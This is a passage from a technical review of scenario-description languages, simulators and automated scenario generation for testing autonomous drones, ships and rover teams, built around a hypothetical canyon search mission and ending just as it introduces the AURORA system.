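New simulator interfaces are still mostly for driving. Scenic 3.1.0 added an interface to the driving simulator MetaDrive and experimental sensors for MetaDrive and CARLA, but its release notes list no new interface for aircraft or vessels. UCSC OSPO offers student projects of 175 or 350 hours to build new simulator interfaces, and both simulators it suggests are for driving.

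Ito and Azumi (2026), in *VAST*, have since connected Scenic to AWSIM, one of those suggestions. They had to write a component that reads AWSIM's map format, because Scenic natively supports a different one. They also added an interpreter to the test framework and made the simulator run in lockstep with Scenic. Both systems were made for cars, and for a canyon or a harbour, a team would also have to build the library of objects.

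### The cost of discarding runs

Discarding a scene wastes almost no time. Ito and Azumi measured less than 0.1 seconds for generating a scene with up to 16 other road users. Discarding a run wastes much more, because the simulator has already simulated some or all of it.

If a proportion *p* of runs meets the requirement, a team needs 1/*p* runs on average to get a usable one. When one run in twenty qualifies, a 30-minute mission takes an average of 20 runs, or 10 hours at real-time speed, while a ten-second cut-in takes 200 seconds. A hundred usable canyon runs would take about 1,000 hours. There is also a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the first 20 runs will qualify. Running faster than real time or on several computers shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of runs.

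According to Scenic's *Execution of Dynamic Scenarios*, Scenic checks at each time step whether a run has already violated a requirement and, if so, rejects it immediately. If the requirement is that something must eventually happen, Scenic can't reject the run until it ends, because the event could still occur in the final second.

Let *T* be the length of the mission and *r* the average time at which a rejected run stops. The expected simulation time for one usable run is then

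*T* + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If *T* is 30 minutes and *p* is one in twenty, this is 30 + 19*r* minutes. The table applies the formula to four invented requirements, each met by one sample in twenty.

| Requirement | When Scenic can reject | Average time for one usable run |
|---|---|---|
| The hiker starts near the canyon's north end | Before the simulation starts | 30 min |
| The drone is above 80 m when the wind rises | 12:00 | 4 h 18 min |
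| The drone is in the northern half when it closes | 20:00 | 6 h 50 min |
| The drone eventually sees the hiker | 30:00 | 10 h |

Authors can therefore save time by setting deadlines. If a test is useful only when the drone sees the hiker before the helicopter arrives, the author can write a *monitor*, a small program that runs alongside the simulation and rejects the run at 18:00 if the drone hasn't seen the hiker by then. After a rejection, Scenic by default draws a new starting scene, because another attempt from the same start might fail in the same way, according to its version 3.0 notes. The team can't keep the first 18 minutes and retry only what follows.

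It is often better to make the intended situation more likely. Ito and Azumi compared two ways of creating dangerous encounters at a blind junction. In one, another vehicle started at a random point on its approach road and set off after a random delay. In the other, it started near the junction and set off when the tested car approached. The share of runs with a near miss or another close encounter rose from 40 to 80 per cent, and the average time to find one fell from 260 to 110 seconds, though there were only 25 runs of each kind. The second method would suit the canyon well. The author could close whichever half the drone is in at minute 20, instead of always closing the northern half and discarding the runs in which the drone is elsewhere.

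OpenSCENARIO DSL doesn't prescribe a solution to this problem, since ASAM leaves the method of finding an acceptable run up to each tool. A tool could plan the helicopter's path in advance, but it can't plan the drone's, because the drone's own control software determines where it goes.

### Tools that lag behind the text

The main objection to relying on extensions is that many tools don't yet support the standard vocabulary. ASAM released the DSL's first version on 20 July 2022, and its *8 Domain model reference* (2024) dates version 2.1.0 to 7 March 2024. More than two years later, *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) reported that older interpreters still stopped with syntax errors when reading the standard's own library files. Those files define its units, actors and actions, so a scenario that imports them would fail before any vehicle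 moved.

Gamage and Gamage wrote a new compiler for CARLA. It first turns the text into a tree that represents its structure, then works out what each name refers to, checks the types, and builds a *behaviour tree*, which determines which actions run at each moment. A registry links each action in the language to the Python code that carries it out in CARLA. The registry also accepts custom actions, so a developer would connect `gnss_outage` there.

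Gamage and Gamage demonstrate the compiler with a lorry that overtakes a car, cuts in and brakes. The car changes lane and flashes its headlights, and both vehicles stop before an obstacle. The scenario is a demanding test of timing and coordination, but it takes place entirely on a road. The compiler doesn't yet cover pedestrians' intentions, right of way at junctions or probabilistic weather, and they warn that its Python code may be too slow for dense traffic. The example file specifies a CARLA map and vehicle models, so another simulator could not run it unchanged.

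In the standard, `one_of` picks one item from a list, but this compiler starts all the items together and stops when the first one finishes. The example relies on this to make the car drive until a gap closes. A canyon scenario that used `one_of` to bring the helicopter in from either the north or the south would start both approaches at once. If tools implement a basic operator differently, a shared library of drone actions won't be enough to make scenarios portable.

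Toolmakers also have to keep up with two languages. In 2022, ASAM planned to merge the XML and DSL languages by the end of 2024, but it released new versions of both in 2026. Support for the older one, XML, lags behind its releases. Ito and Azumi note that Scenario Simulator v2, a test framework for the open-source driving software Autoware, reads only OpenSCENARIO 1.2, although ASAM has released XML 1.4.

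Even a tool that reads a scenario correctly may ignore part of it. OpenScenarioEngine is an open-source program that runs XML scenarios. A developer's copy of its user guide, Eclipse Foundation's *OpenScenarioEngine*, puts a tick beside the action that sets the weather but notes that the engine does not interpret wind. The main version may have changed since then.

The same guide lists support for custom commands as complete. A team that wanted to simulate wind in this engine would have to send it as a custom command, even though the standard already defines wind.

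## The case for purpose-built mission languages

An extension can add an action for a satellite outage to a driving language, but it doesn't specify what the drone must still achieve despite the outage. Some researchers want a language that covers both, with its own concepts for missions. Every statement would have an exact mathematical meaning, so that software could use the same text to run a test and evaluate the result.

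SCSL is a recent attempt at a mission language for any kind of vehicle, and Peleska and colleagues tried it on a team of salvage rovers. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has taken a different approach for ships, in which engineers draw charts instead of typing formulas.

### How SCSL describes a mission

An SCSL test consists of *elementary scenarios*, each covering one part of the mission. Every rover goes through `Approach`, `Pickup` and `Return` in that order, and all the rovers do so in parallel. Other scenarios run at the same time to simulate the command centre, deal with lost rovers and check the mission as a whole.

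An elementary scenario can have a precondition, which determines when it starts. The rest describes behaviour, partly in linear temporal logic. SCSL writes "always" as **G**, "eventually" as **F**, "next" as **X** and "until" as **U**. The deadline for reaching the goods, for example, is

(*t* < *t*_arrival) **U** (at least *m* rovers have arrived)

The clock must stay below the deadline until enough rovers have arrived. The author doesn't have to list which rovers might get there or by what route.

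However, such formulas often accept runs that nobody wanted, as Peleska and colleagues found in their own work. SCSL therefore adds *guarded actions*, which are instructions to do something when a condition holds. The simulated command centre uses them to assign work. When a rover is waiting at the destination and items remain, an action takes the next item off the list and assigns it to the waiting rover with the lowest number. A formula then requires the command centre to send that rover the matching order.

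Each scenario also has a *frame*, a list of the variables it may change. If the frame is empty, the scenario is an observer, which reports a failure when the vehicles violate one of its formulas. Otherwise, the scenario is a stimulator, and the test software sets the variables in the frame to make the formulas true.

Test software can therefore use the same formula either to generate a component's behaviour or to check it. In the rover test, a formula requires the command centre to keep sending the destination to every rover still on its way. The centre is simulated, so its commands are in the frame and the test software generates them. If the team later connected a real command centre, they could empty the frame and use the same formula to check the centre's commands.

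For the canyon, a stimulator could freeze the drone's reported position during the outage, while an observer checked that the drone left the closed area in time. In slightly simplified notation, with *t* in seconds:

```
elementary scenario FrozenPosition(d: Drone)
    spec G(t >= 930 => X not active);
    initact frame := {d.reportedPos};
    cndact [t = 840] / held := d.reportedPos;
    cndact [t > 840] / d.reportedPos := held;
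end scenario

elementary scenario LeaveNorthernHalf(d: Drone)
    spec G(t >= 1260 => not inNorth(d.truePos));
    initact frame := {};
end scenario
```

The first scenario stores the position at 14:00 and keeps feeding it to the drone until the scenario ends at 15:30. The second scenario changes nothing, but fails the drone if its true position is in the northern half at any time from 21:00 onwards.

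SCSL also allows for the delays in real control software, which reads its inputs and updates its outputs in cycles. In the example, a rover completes one cycle for every 20 observations by the test equipment. A command that arrives just after a cycle has begun waits 19 observations for the next cycle, which takes another 20. SCSL therefore takes "next" to mean within 2*c* − 1 observations, where *c* is the longest cycle among the components involved. The limit is 39 if the rover's cycle is the longest. If "next" meant the very next observation, a rover that was working correctly would fail the test.

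The other operators are defined for tests that end. "Eventually" means before the scenario finishes, and "always" means that no violation occurs while the scenario is active. A vehicle that passes an "always" check could still break the rule after the scenario ends.

### Working out the test during the run

An author can't write all the steps of the rover test in advance, because nobody knows which rovers will arrive or in what order. A fixed list of commands would soon send rovers to the wrong items. The prototype SCSL tools therefore work out some of the steps while the test runs.

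The tools first translate each scenario into an automaton, a network of states and permitted transitions. To simulate the command centre, a constraint solver takes the rovers' latest status messages and finds commands that allow a permitted transition. The tools turn an observer's automaton into ordinary C++ code, so it needs no solver. If the rover's behaviour fits several transitions, the observer follows all of them and reports a violation only when none is left. Generating each of these programs took 0.6 to 1.6 seconds.

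Participants can also change during the run. SCSL stores them and their connections in a *collaboration*. When a rover enters an exclusion zone, such as a cliff edge, a scenario deletes the rover and its connections. The command centre's formulas apply only to rovers that still exist, so the test can continue without the deleted rover. A scenario can also add participants. In the canyon, it could add the helicopter at 18:00 and connect its position reports to the drone.

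### The rover that lost its position

Peleska and colleagues tested a positioning fault with three simulated rovers and three items. The mission would pass if the rovers recovered every item and at least two of them survived.

Rover 3 was heading for an item at (5,7), and an exclusion zone at (5,4) was in its way. Five seconds after the start, a stimulator froze the rover's reported position at (5,1). The rover kept driving, but its navigation software kept receiving the same position and did not steer around the zone. The test software still had the true position. When the fault ended, the reported position jumped to (5,4), and the rover's status changed to "dead". Less than five seconds later, the command centre reassigned Rover 3's item to Rover 2. The mission passed, and the test took 75 seconds.

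Rover 3's own three checks also reported a pass. The main formula in `Approach`, put into words, is

**F**(in an exclusion zone, or stuck, or faulty, or given another command, or at the destination)

Entering the exclusion zone makes this formula true, just as reaching the destination would. `Pickup` and `Return` include the same alternative, which Peleska and colleagues give as the reason both checks passed. Under SCSL's scheduling rules, those two checks would not start once a scenario had deleted the rover, so they could not fail then either.

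This is deliberate, because the mission allows for losses. But a pass from `Approach` means only that the rover's journey ended in one of the expected ways, and a summary that counted passes would include three for a destroyed rover. Separate results for "arrived" and "lost" would prevent that misunderstanding.

The mission passed because the other two rovers survived and the team recovered all three items. The same run would have failed under the arrival criterion in the language's general example, because there were three items and only two rovers reached the destination. That criterion counts rovers that have returned with an item, so a rover that makes two trips counts once. Even with exact notation, someone has to choose whether to measure success by vehicles or goods, and a run can pass or fail depending on that choice.

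The published code is also ambiguous about which position the exclusion-zone checks use. The fault scenario overwrites `r.pos`, and the checks read a variable with the same name. Peleska and colleagues explain that the test software receives the true position separately, but the formulas don't show this. A check that read the frozen value would miss the rover entering the zone, so the canyon code above uses two variables.

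A second experiment varied the distance to the items and the deadline for arrival:

| Distance | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 20 s | Pass |
| 15 steps | 20 s | Pass |
| 15 steps | 10 s | Fail |
| 25 steps | 20 s | Fail |

The results are consistent with rover speeds between 0.75 and 1.25 steps per second. They show that the deadline check works but little about the rovers, since anyone who knew the rovers' speed could have predicted all four results.

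Some simple preliminary runs were more informative. When only one route led around an exclusion zone, the rover failed to follow that route, which exposed a fault in the navigation software.

The experiments all took place on a two-dimensional plane. They show that SCSL can introduce a fault, handle the loss of a vehicle and evaluate the team's result. They include no wind, slopes or battery drain, so they don't show how well the language would handle the physical conditions in the canyon.

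### Charts that become ship monitors

DLR's language, maritime Traffic Sequence Charts, extends a charting language for cars. *A Visual Formalism for the Specification of Maritime Traffic Scenarios* introduced it because no existing maritime language suited the task. A chart is a row of sketches, each showing one phase of an encounter from above. Lines between the ships specify distances, arrows specify angles, and labels specify values such as speed.

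The sketches replace vague instructions. Austel, Steidel and Westphal, in *Formal Specification of Traffic Scenarios in Scenario-based Testing of Maritime Assistance Systems*, began with a developer's request for a ship to move slowly with an object a few metres ahead or slightly to port. After interviewing the test engineer, they drew a sketch with a distance of 10 to 15 m between centres, a bearing from straight ahead to 10 degrees to port, and a speed of 1.5 to 2 knots. Software can convert each line or arrow into part of a formula. The distance line, for example, supplies

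dist(ship.pos, obj.pos) < 15 m

A more complex chart describes a test of a commercial system that recognises other vessels from camera images. The ship passes two nearly stationary vessels so that one gradually hides the other. The chart sketches three phases, and a run matches it if the run can be split into three consecutive stretches that fit the sketches in order. A crew can follow the drawing, and software can check whether they carried out the intended test. The check matters because wind and current can push a ship off the planned course even if the crew understood the instructions.

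Hake, Austel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assessment of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, use charts to generate tests and to judge them. Their example is a ship about 40 m long with a faster ship coming up behind it. They first worked out how a current could contribute to a collision. With a current from astern, a ship moves more slowly through the water than over the ground. If the autopilot ignores the current, it overestimates the flow of water past the rudder and plans a sharper turn than the ship can make.

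They then drew an encounter in which the ships would collide after six minutes if the slower one kept its course and speed. Software translated the chart into a set of constraints, and a solver found paths that satisfied them. The software divided the six minutes into 18 steps of 20 seconds and represented each ship's path in each step as a Bézier curve, a smooth curve defined by a few control points. The curve always stays within the polygon formed by its control points, so the software can guarantee the intended geometry throughout a step by constraining those points.

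The solver can produce many different versions of the same encounter. For each test, the engineers discard the planned path of the ship under test and let its own control system steer. A second chart specifies what that ship must do:

| Phase | Situation | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ships more than 400 m apart | Keep to 4.5–5.5 knots and an almost constant course |
| 2 | Ships 200–500 m apart | May speed up and turn right |
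| 3 | Other ship still passing | Stay at least 100 m from its projected course |
| 4 | Other ship ahead, to the left | Encounter finished |

The tools use this chart to build a monitor that checks the run while it is in progress. At regular intervals, the monitor receives the ships' positions, speeds and courses, identifies which sketches they match, and checks the order of the phases. Its verdict is "satisfied" if the ship has met the requirement, "violated" if it no longer can, and "inconclusive" if the outcome is still open. In the canyon, a drone in the northern half at 20:40 would get "inconclusive" because it would still have 20 seconds to leave.

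Hake and colleagues show two simulated runs. In the first, the ship turned right, moved more than 160 m clear of the other ship's projected course, and passed. In the second, the ship began the same way but turned back towards its original route too early. It came within 100 m of the projected course before the other ship had passed, and the monitor reported a violation, which lets a team stop the run early.

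These runs are weak evidence about the effect of the current, even though the current was the reason for the test. The software that generates the ships' paths doesn't model wind or current, leaving both to the simulator, and Hake and colleagues don't report a current speed for either run. The result shows that the monitor can detect a wrong manoeuvre, but not that a current would cause one.

DLR has also tried a monitor at sea. *Using Monitoring of Maritime Traffic Scenarios in the Validation of Maritime Systems* (Austel, Panneke and colleagues, 2025) describes applying a prototype to several simulated and physical tests of one scenario. In the conference slides, the example is a ship approaching a quay wall, and the physical experiment used a research ship. The trials show that a monitor built from a chart can work with data from a real vessel, but they cover a single manoeuvre rather than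 a whole autonomous mission.

The slides list unreliable input data as a problem for future work. If jamming corrupts the position data of the survey boat in the harbour and the monitor reads the same data, the monitor could pass a boat that is in the wrong place. A sea trial would therefore need another way to measure the true position, such as tracking the boat from the shore.

The charts are also limited for aircraft because they show positions in only two dimensions. A drone 200 m directly above a helicopter would be at zero distance from it on the chart. An engineer could add height as an ordinary number, but the lines in the drawing would not show the true separation.

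Most of the published examples involve traffic encounters. Wetzig (2025), also at DLR, describes a monitor that plugs into a maritime traffic simulator and checks Rule 10 of the international collision regulations, which covers ships in traffic lanes. Charts could describe longer sequences, but engineers would have to add things like battery charge and survey progress to the underlying model.

### DNV's format for traffic situations

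DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, has published a simpler alternative. DNV's *TrafficSituation* is a data format that lists the ship under test, the other ships, their routes and the surrounding conditions. Its environment section includes some of the things that OpenSCENARIO leaves out:

| Condition | What the format includes |
|---|---|
| Wind | Speed and direction |
| Current | Speed and direction |
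| Waves | Height, period, direction and type of wave spectrum |
| Visibility | Distance in nautical miles |
| Sensor faults | No standard field |
| Pass criteria | No standard field |

Each condition has only one value for the whole situation, so the standard fields can't describe a tide that turns during the survey. Suppose the survey boat moves through the water at 2 m/s and has to travel 1,000 m out and 1,000 m back in a current of 0.8 m/s. If the current keeps the same direction, it slows the boat on one leg and speeds it up on the other, so the trip takes about 20 minutes. If the tide turns so that the boat faces the current both ways, the trip takes about 28 minutes. A boat could therefore pass a test with a constant current but run out of power in the real harbour.

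An author can give a ship a different speed on each leg of its route or delay its appearance, so a fishing boat could join the harbour scenario after ten minutes. Another field records the type of positioning device, such as GPS or Galileo, but can't make the device fail.

DNV allows additional properties, so a team could add a changing current or a period of jamming. As with extensions to OpenSCENARIO, each simulator would need code to interpret the new properties. Some simulators already model faulty positions in their own way. Berg and Morris (2025) built one that adds noise and other errors to ships' positions before passing them to a collision-avoidance system, and varied the errors systematically to see how performance changed.

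### Earlier languages for aircraft and vehicle teams

Languages for particular kinds of mission already exist. Peleska and colleagues mention the Aviation Scenario Definition Language, a graphical language for formally describing aircraft landings. Landing is only one phase of a drone's mission, although it is a difficult one in wind.

Marques, Ribeiro and colleagues in Lisbon and Porto went further towards whole missions with the Networked Vehicles' Language. *NVL* describes a mission in which three underwater vehicles survey neighbouring areas and an aircraft then collects their data. The program requires three underwater vehicles, without naming particular ones, and allows five minutes to find them, then an hour for them to finish their surveys. It selects an aircraft only when the surveys are complete. The programmer can also specify what happens if a step fails, such as waiting an hour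 and starting again.

The mission took 45 minutes in simulation. In September 2014, the team tried parts of it in Leixões harbour, near Porto, with two real underwater vehicles and a third simulated on a laptop. The surveys took 20 minutes rather than the simulated 29 because harbour security restricted the area. No aircraft took part, so one of the underwater vehicles collected the data instead.

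The harbour trial used real vehicles in a real mission, unlike SCSL's published experiments. But NVL is a language for carrying out missions, not for testing them. An NVL program consists of tasks and instructions for assigning vehicles to them, with no separate description of disturbances such as currents. Its deadlines could serve as simple pass criteria, but a vehicle that finishes its survey on time can still miss the deadline if the message reporting it arrives late. Marques and colleagues left a language construct for teams of vehicles to future work.

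### The price of a new language

Engineers would have to learn whichever of these languages they used, and temporal logic is easy to get wrong. The formulas for Rover 3 are short, but it takes some thought to see that they allow a destroyed rover to pass. Peleska and colleagues plan to use language models to write formulas from ordinary English, and to check the results. In one check, an engineer would look at generated example runs that satisfy the formula and judge whether they match the intention. In the rover test, an example of a rover driving into an exclusion zone and passing would at least have led the engineer to ask whether that run should pass.

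DLR's charts are meant to avoid this difficulty, and a sketch with distances on it is easier to read than the equivalent formula. Austel, Steidel and Westphal demonstrate this with two worked examples. They don't measure how often crews or engineers misread a chart, which would be better evidence.

Having few users is a bigger problem for these languages than having an unfamiliar notation. SCSL has a prototype toolset and one worked example, in two versions, and its next planned case study is railway signalling. The research on maritime charts comes mainly from one DLR institute. A drone company that adopted either language would probably have to connect it to its own simulator and persuade its suppliers to use it too. OpenSCENARIO's tools are incomplete, but several independent groups are working on them.

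The new languages also leave most of the physics for others to model. Peleska and colleagues designed SCSL for use in any domain, and they expect libraries of elementary scenarios to supply physical laws and typical manoeuvres. They describe this as easy but haven't published such a library for wind or water. A canyon test would need a model of how gusts move the drone, how its motors respond and how quickly the battery drains.

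Writing that model in SCSL itself could be impractical. SCSL's generated simulations use a constraint solver while they run, and non-linear constraints are usually harder to solve. Aerodynamic forces are non-linear, since drag rises roughly with the square of the airspeed. Hake and colleagues avoided this problem in their ship charts by replacing non-linear relations with linear bounds. It would make more sense to connect SCSL to an existing flight simulator and have SCSL handle the timing, faults and verdict. But then SCSL would depend on the same simulators as the languages it was meant to improve on.

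It isn't clear how much a team would gain in return. Peleska and colleagues argue that OpenSCENARIO doesn't support arbitrary domains, but they cite the XML version and don't try the salvage mission in the newer, extensible DSL. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the mission needed a new language or only a good library and a separate checker.

There is also little evidence on the older alternative, *model-based testing*, in which engineers model everything the system may do and derive tests from that model. Peleska and colleagues argue, plausibly, that separate scenarios are easier to write than a complete model of a complex team of robots, but they know of no comprehensive study that compares the two methods across different domains. They plan to start with the railway case study, comparing the effort of writing the models and the number of faults each method finds. One option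 is to plant faults in the software and count how many the tests detect.

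## The case that writing scenarios by hand is the main obstacle

Whatever notation a team uses, testing a mission in a canyon with a hiker and a helicopter means someone has to build the scene, rebuild it for a second simulator and read the logs afterwards. Some researchers think this labour holds testing back more than gaps in the languages or simulators do. *AURORA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about tests that combine drones with road traffic. For each new scenario, researchers choose a map, place the actors, plan the drone's route, synchronise the simulators, set the triggers and define success, all by hand. This work often limits how many scenarios they can try more than the simulators' capabilities do.

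Agrawal and colleagues offer support for both sides. They concede that most simulators have the basic functions for a drone test, but they also write that current simulators don't adequately support wind or degraded satellite positioning. Both statements can be true if the functions exist but are crude, like a command that sets one wind speed for the whole canyon. The labour argument is therefore strongest for tests that existing simulators can already run.

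### Building the canyon by hand

Some simulators leave users to build most of the environment themselves, as Agrawal and colleagues complain. For the canyon, an engineer would have to complete at least six tasks, and a mistake in any of them could invalidate the test without stopping the run.

| Job | In the canyon | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Turn elevation data into a solid surface | Flatten a ledge that should block the drone's view |
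| Vegetation | Place trees and bushes of the right size and density | Leave the hiker in plain sight |
| Collision shapes | Give every rock and tree a solid form | Let the drone fly through branches |
| Sensors | Set the camera's position and each sensor's noise | Make the satellite outage harmless because the other sensors are too good |
| Actors | Put the hiker on walkable ground and the helicopter clear of the walls | Start the hiker inside a boulder |
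| Events | Schedule the wind, the outage, the helicopter and the closure | Close the northern half after the drone has left it |

Collision shapes are easy to overlook. Simulators often keep two versions of a tree, a detailed one for the camera and a much simpler one for detecting contact. If the simple version is a box around the whole crown, the simulator can register a crash when the drone flies through empty air between the branches.

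Measured times for this work are hard to find. Agrawal and colleagues refer to "week-long setup bottlenecks" but don't break the week down into tasks. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020), a survey of developers, mentions a considerable investment of time but gives no figure for a single scene. Chur and colleagues go further and say that a simulation that matches the real world is often infeasible to build.

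Many researchers avoid the job by reusing existing environments. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026) introduces MissionBench, a set of missions for drones that language models steer using camera images. The missions take place in five ready-made environments, including a city, a forest and a savannah. The researchers designed each mission by hand and placed the relevant objects themselves, and a human pilot then flew it to provide a reference. They didn't have to build the terrain or the trees, but they still had to do the last two jobs in the table. Reuse also limits a team to the environments available, which don't include a canyon.

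### Generating the place from data

Public map data can replace much of the modelling. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a simulated copy of the site of a drone competition, the SPRIN-D Challenge. The team took the terrain from an elevation model and the buildings from public 3D models. They identified woods and bushes in satellite images and used software to fill those areas with plants. They tried several versions of their positioning software in the copy before flying the real drone, and theirs was a winning entry. Their task, flying kilometres without satellite positioning, has a lot in common with the canyon.

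Labra Caso, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *Arboreus*, automate more of the process for northern forests. The user enters the coordinates and size of a real site. A European satellite map divides the ground into 10 m squares and gives the share of each square that tree crowns cover. For each square, the software draws the number of trees *N* from a binomial distribution:

*N* ~ Binomial(*T*, *c*)

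Here *T* is the largest number of trees the user allows in a square and *c* is the share covered. With *T* at 20 and 60 per cent cover, a square has 12 trees on average, and usually between 10 and 14. A second map shows whether broadleaved trees or conifers dominate. The software plants birches where broadleaved trees dominate and an even mix of pine and spruce where conifers do, unless the user has better information. Each new draw produces a different forest on the same site, so a team can check that a drone's success didn't depend on one lucky arrangement of trees.

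The ground heights come from Swedish survey data. Looking up every point would take too long, so the software looks up the height at each tree and interpolates between them. Across 50 generated sites, the typical error was about 17 cm. The error would probably be larger in a canyon. Few trees grow on a cliff face, so the software could turn a sheer wall into a slope between the trees at its foot and those at its top.

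Scale is another difficulty. The 25 forests that Labra Caso and colleagues published cover 1,000 m² each, equal to a square about 32 m on a side. If the canyon were 2 km long and 300 m wide, it would cover 600 times that area and, at one tree per 5 m², contain 120,000 trees. Labra Caso and colleagues warn that detailed trees can make the files for large forests prohibitively big. *AgriGen* (2026), which generates large farm landscapes, loads terrain and plants progressively while the simulator runs to handle their size. But it creates its hills from random noise, so it would give the team a plausible valley instead of the canyon where they intend to fly.

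Arboreus worlds work in Gazebo, the game engine Unreal and Nvidia's Isaac Sim, which saves some rebuilding when a team changes simulator. The software leaves collision responses, sensors and lighting to the chosen simulator. Of the jobs in the table, it automates most of the first two and only part of the third.

Generated places can also look wrong. According to *Zero-Shot UAV Navigation in Forests via Relightable 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026), surfaces made by artists or by formula tend to be too clean or repetitive, and drones trained among them do badly in real, disordered forests. In the canyon, this matters most during the search, because a hiker's jacket may stand out more among identical trees than among real ones. The alternative is to reconstruct a scene from real images. Gaussian splatting does this with a cloud of soft coloured blobs, which a computer can quickly draw from any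 viewpoint.

*FlyMirage* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest cost figures. A language model writes a description of a place, an image generator draws it, and a third model turns the text and picture into a 3D scene made of such blobs. Other software labels the objects and plans flights between them. The process takes about an hour per scene and costs about $2 in fees, and nobody edits the result. Li and colleagues made 1,100 scenes, which would take one computer about 46 days and cost roughly $2,200.

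That price does not apply to a canyon, though. The average flight in these scenes is 4.83 m long, which the canyon drone covers in a third of a second at top speed. All six categories of scene are built spaces, such as homes, offices and stations. Li and colleagues made the scenes to train navigation models, for which realistic images matter more than wind or battery drain.

### From a sentence to a simulated flight

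Language models can also write the scenario itself. Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, describe AutoSimTest, an earlier system from the group that designed AutonomyLens. It divides the work among four *agents*, each a language model with its own instructions and reference material:

1. A developer states an aim in ordinary English, such as testing whether a drone can track a missing person.
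2. The scenario agent looks for similar cases among 205 reports of real drone incidents. It then writes a blueprint of the environment, the mission and the properties to check.
3. A person reviews the blueprint and can ask for changes.
4. The mission agent writes the autopilot's instructions, and the environment agent writes the simulator's settings file.
5. Fixed rules check both files, for instance that the drone stays below 400 feet, and return any errors to the agent responsible.
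6. After the run, the analytics agent picks out the relevant measurements and plots them. A model that can interpret images reads the plots and writes a report.

The last step deals with analyzing flight logs, a task unrelated to scenario languages. A flight log contains hundreds of time series, which existing tools can plot but developers have to interpret themselves. One developer told Duvvuru and colleagues that "when something goes wrong, analyzing that is a real challenge".

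The team ran one generated scenario, a city patrol over New York in a 15 m/s wind. Its files worked unchanged with two open-source autopilots, PX4 in AirSim (a drone simulator built on a game engine) and ArduPilot in its own simulator. The team also generated 25 scenarios for five kinds of work, including search and rescue. Two of the researchers judged all 25 relevant and useful, and all the files passed the automatic checks. Those checks covered format and permitted values for hypothetical drones, so passing them doesn't mean that the 25 missions flew successfully.

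The scenarios also overlapped. For instance, avoiding obstacles over flooded ground is much the same test as avoiding them in smoke. The researchers measured this overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. It averaged 0.24 for search and rescue but 0.54 for package delivery.

In a separate test, the analytics agent found the fault in all seven logs from flights with a deliberately broken sensor. This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than it sounds. The researchers asked about five properties per log, and in their accelerometer example all five concerned the accelerometer, so the agent had a strong hint about where to look. They also don't report testing the agent on logs without a fault, which would show how often it raises false alarms.

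AutoSimTest would not yet produce the canyon mission. Its environment agent writes a simulation's starting settings, so it could set the wind to 4 m/s or 11 m/s, but it has no step for changing the wind from one speed to the other at minute 12.

Duvvuru and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that labour is the main obstacle. They interviewed four drone developers from their own network, three of whom tried the scenario agent. The developers liked the detail in its blueprints but said that current simulators couldn't run such complex scenarios without substantial improvements. One blueprint involved a person drowning in a river, but AirSim and similar simulators couldn't reproduce the person's movements. AutoSimTest used Phi-3, a small Microsoft model that is far behind today's best. A stronger model would probably write better blueprints, but the simulator still couldn't reproduce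 those movements.

### The 50 to 80 per cent saving

AutonomyLens is meant to go further than AutoSimTest. Its scenarios would change over time, and a language model would translate each one into commands for whichever simulator the team uses. The same software would control the random seeds and the schedule, so that runs in different simulators could be compared. It would also suggest follow-up tests, as in the canyon example. Developers would review everything the model proposes. Agrawal and colleagues have published the design but no experiments with it.

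They justify the effort with an estimate from their initial interviews with practitioners that automating test runs and the analysis of results could cut validation work by 50 to 80 per cent. They don't say how many people they interviewed or how those people arrived at the number, so it is an expectation rather than a measured saving.

The figure also weakens the case for blaming environment construction. Automating a set of tasks can't save more time than those tasks take. If building the canyon takes 24 hours of a 40-hour week, automating everything else saves at most 40 per cent. A saving of 50 to 80 per cent is possible only if running tests and analysing results take at least that share of the work. The practitioners may have been thinking of teams that reuse the same few places and rarely need to build new terrain.

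### Fifty thousand scenarios that nobody flew

In *UAVBench*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2025) show how easily a language model can produce scenarios in bulk. They defined a standard form for a drone mission, with sections for the aircraft, weather, airspace, route, other traffic, safety distances, faults and radio links. Their software selected a combination of mission, place, weather and aircraft, and a language model filled in the rest. They published 50,000 scenarios that passed their checks.

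The form includes things that OpenSCENARIO lacks. Each fault has a start time, a type, a duration and a severity, so the canyon's outage would be

(840 s, GNSS jamming, 90 s, severity)

The form allows only one wind speed, one wind direction and one gust strength per scenario, with no times attached. A user can therefore schedule the outage but not the rise in the wind. OpenSCENARIO DSL has the opposite problem, so a team that wanted to schedule both would have to extend the form or the language.

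The form also states when a mission is possible on the energy available. If the drone uses power *P*ₖ during step *k* and each step lasts Δ*t* seconds, then

Σ *P*ₖ Δ*t* ≤ (1 − *r*) · *E* · 3600

where *E* is the battery's capacity in watt-hours and *r* is the share held in reserve. With a 100 Wh battery and the canyon's 20 per cent reserve, the drone has 288,000 joules for its 30 minutes, or 160 watts on average. Ferrag and colleagues estimate power as a fixed amount for hovering, plus a term that grows with the cube of the speed and another for manoeuvring. They define the speed simply as the drone's velocity, but it needs to be the speed through the air. A drone making 4 m/s over the ground against an 11 m/s wind is flying at 15 m/s, and (15/4)³ makes the drag term about 53 times larger.

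A rule-based check could catch that kind of error before anyone runs the scenario, but the published checking procedure doesn't list the energy calculation among its four stages. Those stages check for missing fields; unsuitable combinations of mission, aircraft and weather; waypoints outside the permitted area; and unsafe separations or implausible faults. The minimum length is also modest, because 600 steps of at most 0.05 seconds are no more than 30 seconds of flight.

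Ferrag and colleagues then turned the scenarios into 50,000 multiple-choice questions to compare how well 32 language models reason about drones, which did not require running any drone software. The dataset shows that filling in the form is no longer a bottleneck, but not how many of the scenarios would unfold as written in a simulator.

### Running a scenario and making it happen

Wu and colleagues tested this with AURORA, which turns a request in ordinary English into a simulation with cars and a drone, then checks whether the requested events took place. They count a run as a silent failure if it finishes but misses at least one monitored condition.

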